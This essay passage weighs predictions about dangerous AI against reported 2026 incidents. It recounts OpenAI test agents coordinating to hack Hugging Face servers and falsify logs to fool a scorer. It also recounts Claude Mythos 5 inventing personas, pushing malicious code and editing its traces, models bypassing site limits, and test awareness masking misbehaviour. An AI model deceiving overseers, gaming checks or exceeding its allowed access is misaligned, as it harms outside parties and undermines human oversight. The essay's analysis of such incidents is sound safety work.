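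The physicist Michael Nielsen has described a further difficulty with the demand. A general account of how AI might kill everyone will sound like science fiction to a sceptic, but an account detailed enough to convince an expert would be close to a recipe, and a responsible person would not publish it. The most persuasive evidence may therefore never appear in a book for the general public, though someone with no evidence could give the same excuse.

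Sceptics can ask for an account of the obstacles, which would be safer to publish. Biologists could estimate how many rounds of experiments a new pathogen would need and how long each would take, and security experts could say at which points somebody would probably notice. Kraus reads the Sable story this way. Sable has to hide its thoughts from its monitors, steal its own weights and get into biological laboratories, and he points out that people could make each of these steps harder without knowing which plan a real AI would choose.

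## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of earlier predictions

In the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies of an AI secretly work together and break into computers that don't belong to their makers. OpenAI's test agents did both in July 2026, ten months after the book came out. The rest of the story may still be fiction, but people who fear superintelligence had been predicting such behaviour for decades, and there were now enough examples to compare with their predictions.

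### Predictions from 1993 to 2019

Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that a much faster mind would escape from confinement. Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that advanced AI would tend to acquire resources and protect itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that an AI with bad aims would have reason to hide them and behave well while it was weak. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors explained in 2019 how ordinary training might produce such a system. A model that realised it was in training might behave well only to stop its developers from changing its goals.

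None of these predictions gave a date or a rate, so the harmless programs of 2015 did not refute them. Evidence came much earlier for a less dramatic prediction, that programs that learn from rewards would often find unintended ways to earn them. Researchers call this reward hacking. About ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

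### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and most of them isolated from one another. To measure the most its models could do, it left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up.

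Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble. The agents used exposed login details, and then previously unknown software flaws, to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI noticed on July 19 and told the public two days later.

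Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that the models were trying to get the test's answers, but the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had an answer and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it, but the attack could not have improved their marks.

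The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the researchers saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

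OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of them ever used the message board. This small share is only limited reassurance, because nearly all the agents on the board during the attack took part in it.

### Fake identities and a false police tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of accident in the same month, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

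In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Some of the test instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs the model misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

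One defence of the model is that it thought everything was part of the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned that the website was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. When AISI replayed the scenario for its October analysis, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, and they also said more often that they were being tested.

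Anthropic also found problems in its own tests. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic said that none of the models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. It later added a fourth case. The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside parties installed, as SecurityWeek reported.

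On October 9 Anthropic reported a milder group of cases from tests and its staff's everyday use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real government forms, used a flaw in a university's website to finish a calculation, and reached public data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police filter marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip.

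### METR's review of the risk report

In August, Anthropic published its own estimate of how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The company raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed the estimate in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

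Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

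Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. We therefore cannot infer from their review what a proper inspection would find.

### How well the predictions did

The clearest reading of these events is that the predictions are coming true. Some of them fit the evidence much better than others.

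| Prediction | Made by | Evidence from 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will get out of confinement | Vinge, 1993 | OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a test that was meant to keep them off it | good |
| It will acquire resources | Omohundro, 2008 | the same agents collected login details and computer access for one another | good |
| It will protect itself | Omohundro, 2008 | some of those agents wrecked their own runs to help the others | poor |
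| It will hide what it is doing | Bostrom, 2014 | Mythos 5 edited its activity to look innocent | good |
| It will behave better when tested | Hubinger and others, 2019 | newer Claude models attack less and more often say they are being tested | unclear |

The third row is a poor fit because agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Defenders of Omohundro can reply that self-preservation was only supposed to be a means to an end, and that many volunteers were nearly out of time or expected to fail anyway. That is a fair answer, but a theory that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice predicts less than it seemed to.

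The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because gaining access is nearly the whole task in a hacking test. The result doesn't show that a model would seek access while pursuing some other goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with almost any goal, so the milder cases from October may be better evidence for it. One model was trying to finish a calculation and another was trying to get some property records. Neither task was about breaking rules, but both models worked around an obstacle when they met one.

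None of the agents clearly had a strange goal of its own. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted to complete its task. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents drifted from their own tasks to helping the group, but the group was still trying to pass the test. The incidents therefore support the claim that a capable agent may do harmful things in pursuit of a harmless goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that training produces AIs with alien desires, which the incidents support much less.

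### Careless experiments

The computer scientist Cal Newport interpreted the Hugging Face attack very differently in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written the day after the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that OpenAI removed the restrictions from a fairly ordinary technology and ran many agents with poor containment. He compared this to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on the motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on like this.

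OpenAI's own findings partly support him, since a better-run company would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT, the rate of attacks on infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for the original test. An internal team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, and the people who handled the security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

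Anthropic seems to have favoured this explanation at first. According to the critic Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

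Carelessness explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they looked for a way out and shared it with other agents. Newport also blames the pursuit of superintelligence for making the companies reckless. But AISI, a government body that isn't racing to build superintelligence, made a similar mistake. It said that leaving internet access open had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

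Newport is right that nothing in these incidents came close to extinction. Nobody died, and in the two most serious cases people or ordinary security measures eventually stopped the agents. But people who fear extinction never claimed that the models of 2026 could cause it. If superintelligence is many technical breakthroughs away, as Newport argues, the warnings are wrong about timing regardless of what the agents did. If it is not, the carelessness becomes part of the danger, because the fourth premise of the argument for extinction is that people will fail to stop the AI.

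### Warnings that arrive in time

Noah Smith was more hopeful. In his March interview with Shapira, months before the July incidents, he said every report of an agent going off course lowered his estimate of the chance of doom. One reason was that an AI that doesn't always obey might refuse a murderous order, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov refused to report a false alarm as a nuclear attack. The other was that people don't take a large danger seriously until they have seen a small version of it. Anyone with a chemistry book could have worked out that fertiliser makes a powerful bomb, he said, but the American authorities started watching fertiliser purchases only after Timothy McVeigh used such a bomb to kill many people.

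The first reason has not held up very well. A few of OpenAI's agents acted like Petrov and refused to continue. Others hesitated, then carried on when another agent told them to go ahead. No one had told Mythos 5 not to deceive people, so it broke no instruction by doing so, but its independence offered little protection.

His second reason has more support, because the incidents led to changes that an essay would not have brought about so quickly. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", paused some of its training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House now requires AI companies to notify anyone their models affect.

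A warning can also fail to prevent another incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. On July 25, AISI's agents began their misconduct in a test with internet access, even though AISI's purpose is to know about such risks. Four days is little time to change a procedure, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. But if a system improved its own abilities within days, the people overseeing it would not have much longer than that to respond.

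Smith's argument also assumes that the failures will be visible, and small at first. Suppose that a model attacks in 20% of the situations it believes are real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises three tests in four, the testers will observe an attack rate of 5%. They might conclude that they had improved a model that once attacked in 20% of tests, when it had only learned to recognise tests. Nobody has shown that this happened with the newer Claude models, which may simply behave better. But the October replay could not rule it out, because attacks fell and remarks about testing increased at the same time.

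### From weak systems to strong ones

All of this evidence comes from systems that people could switch off. Safety researchers have long said that good behaviour by such systems is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because a weak AI with bad aims would also have reason to behave well. This argument exasperates critics such as the founders of Mechanize, who could reply that a few weeks of bad behaviour by chatbots also proves nothing if a decade of good behaviour doesn't.

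The two kinds of evidence need not count equally. Suppose we think it equally likely that a training method instils decent motives that would last and that it produces only a thin layer of good manners. With lasting motives, a model would misbehave badly in a series of tests 2% of the time, and with thin manners 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Result of the tests | Chance that the good manners are thin |
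|---|---|
| before any tests | 50% |
| serious misconduct | 94% |
| good behaviour | 42% |

It is fair to treat bad behaviour here as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. A bridge that collapses under a car will not carry a lorry, but one that holds the car may or may not. Good behaviour is still some evidence, as it was in the calculation about alien drives, so anyone whose estimate of the danger rises after every incident and never falls after a quiet year is making a mistake.

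The bad behaviour of 2026 is mainly evidence about the training method. The Claude models in Anthropic's July cases had been through their normal safety training, and only the outer safeguards were missing. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the claim that present methods already make AI reliably well behaved and need only be continued. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would be hostile, since developers may change the methods before anyone builds one.

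So far, conduct has carried over poorly from one present system to another, and from one kind of misconduct to another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described methods for testing a model's alignment. In an early round of tests, AISI found no case in which three Anthropic models sabotaged research, though it warned that a sophisticated model might do so only when confident of success. In a later round, AISI gave models a piece of sabotage already under way and reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. Yet Opus 4.7 was one of the three models that got into real computer systems in Anthropic's own tests.

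Mythos 5's statements about attacking real people did not match its actions, which is a similar failure. OpenAI found the opposite problem, in which training generalised too far. It believes that training some agents to work in teams led others, which were supposed to work alone, to look for teammates.

Bad conduct doesn't always carry over to later models either. Anthropic says, according to SecurityWeek, that the models it has trained since differ considerably in their readiness to risk harming real systems. Unless those models have just become better at spotting tests, critics can fairly say that a fault in one generation is a weak guide to the next, and that developers found and corrected this one, as the critics expected.

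The good record of AI in everyday use comes from models with filters and monitors around them, run by people who can end the session. It is good evidence that this arrangement works for systems of today's ability, but it doesn't show that we could trust a superintelligence. METR's reviewers were reassured chiefly by the limits on what the models could do, and a superintelligence by definition would not have those limits.

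The people who fear extinction also cannot treat Mythos 5's behaviour as a small-scale version of a superintelligence's. Part of its misconduct may have come from confusion about what was real, and a more capable system might be less easily confused. Such a system might also understand better what its developers wanted, but none of the incidents shows whether it would care, which is the old question about goals.

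Companies have to make this kind of inference all the time. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the present ones. That reasoning is sensible when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. But the report's stated limitations include that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either would invalidate the inference, and the developers might not find out until after they had relied on it.
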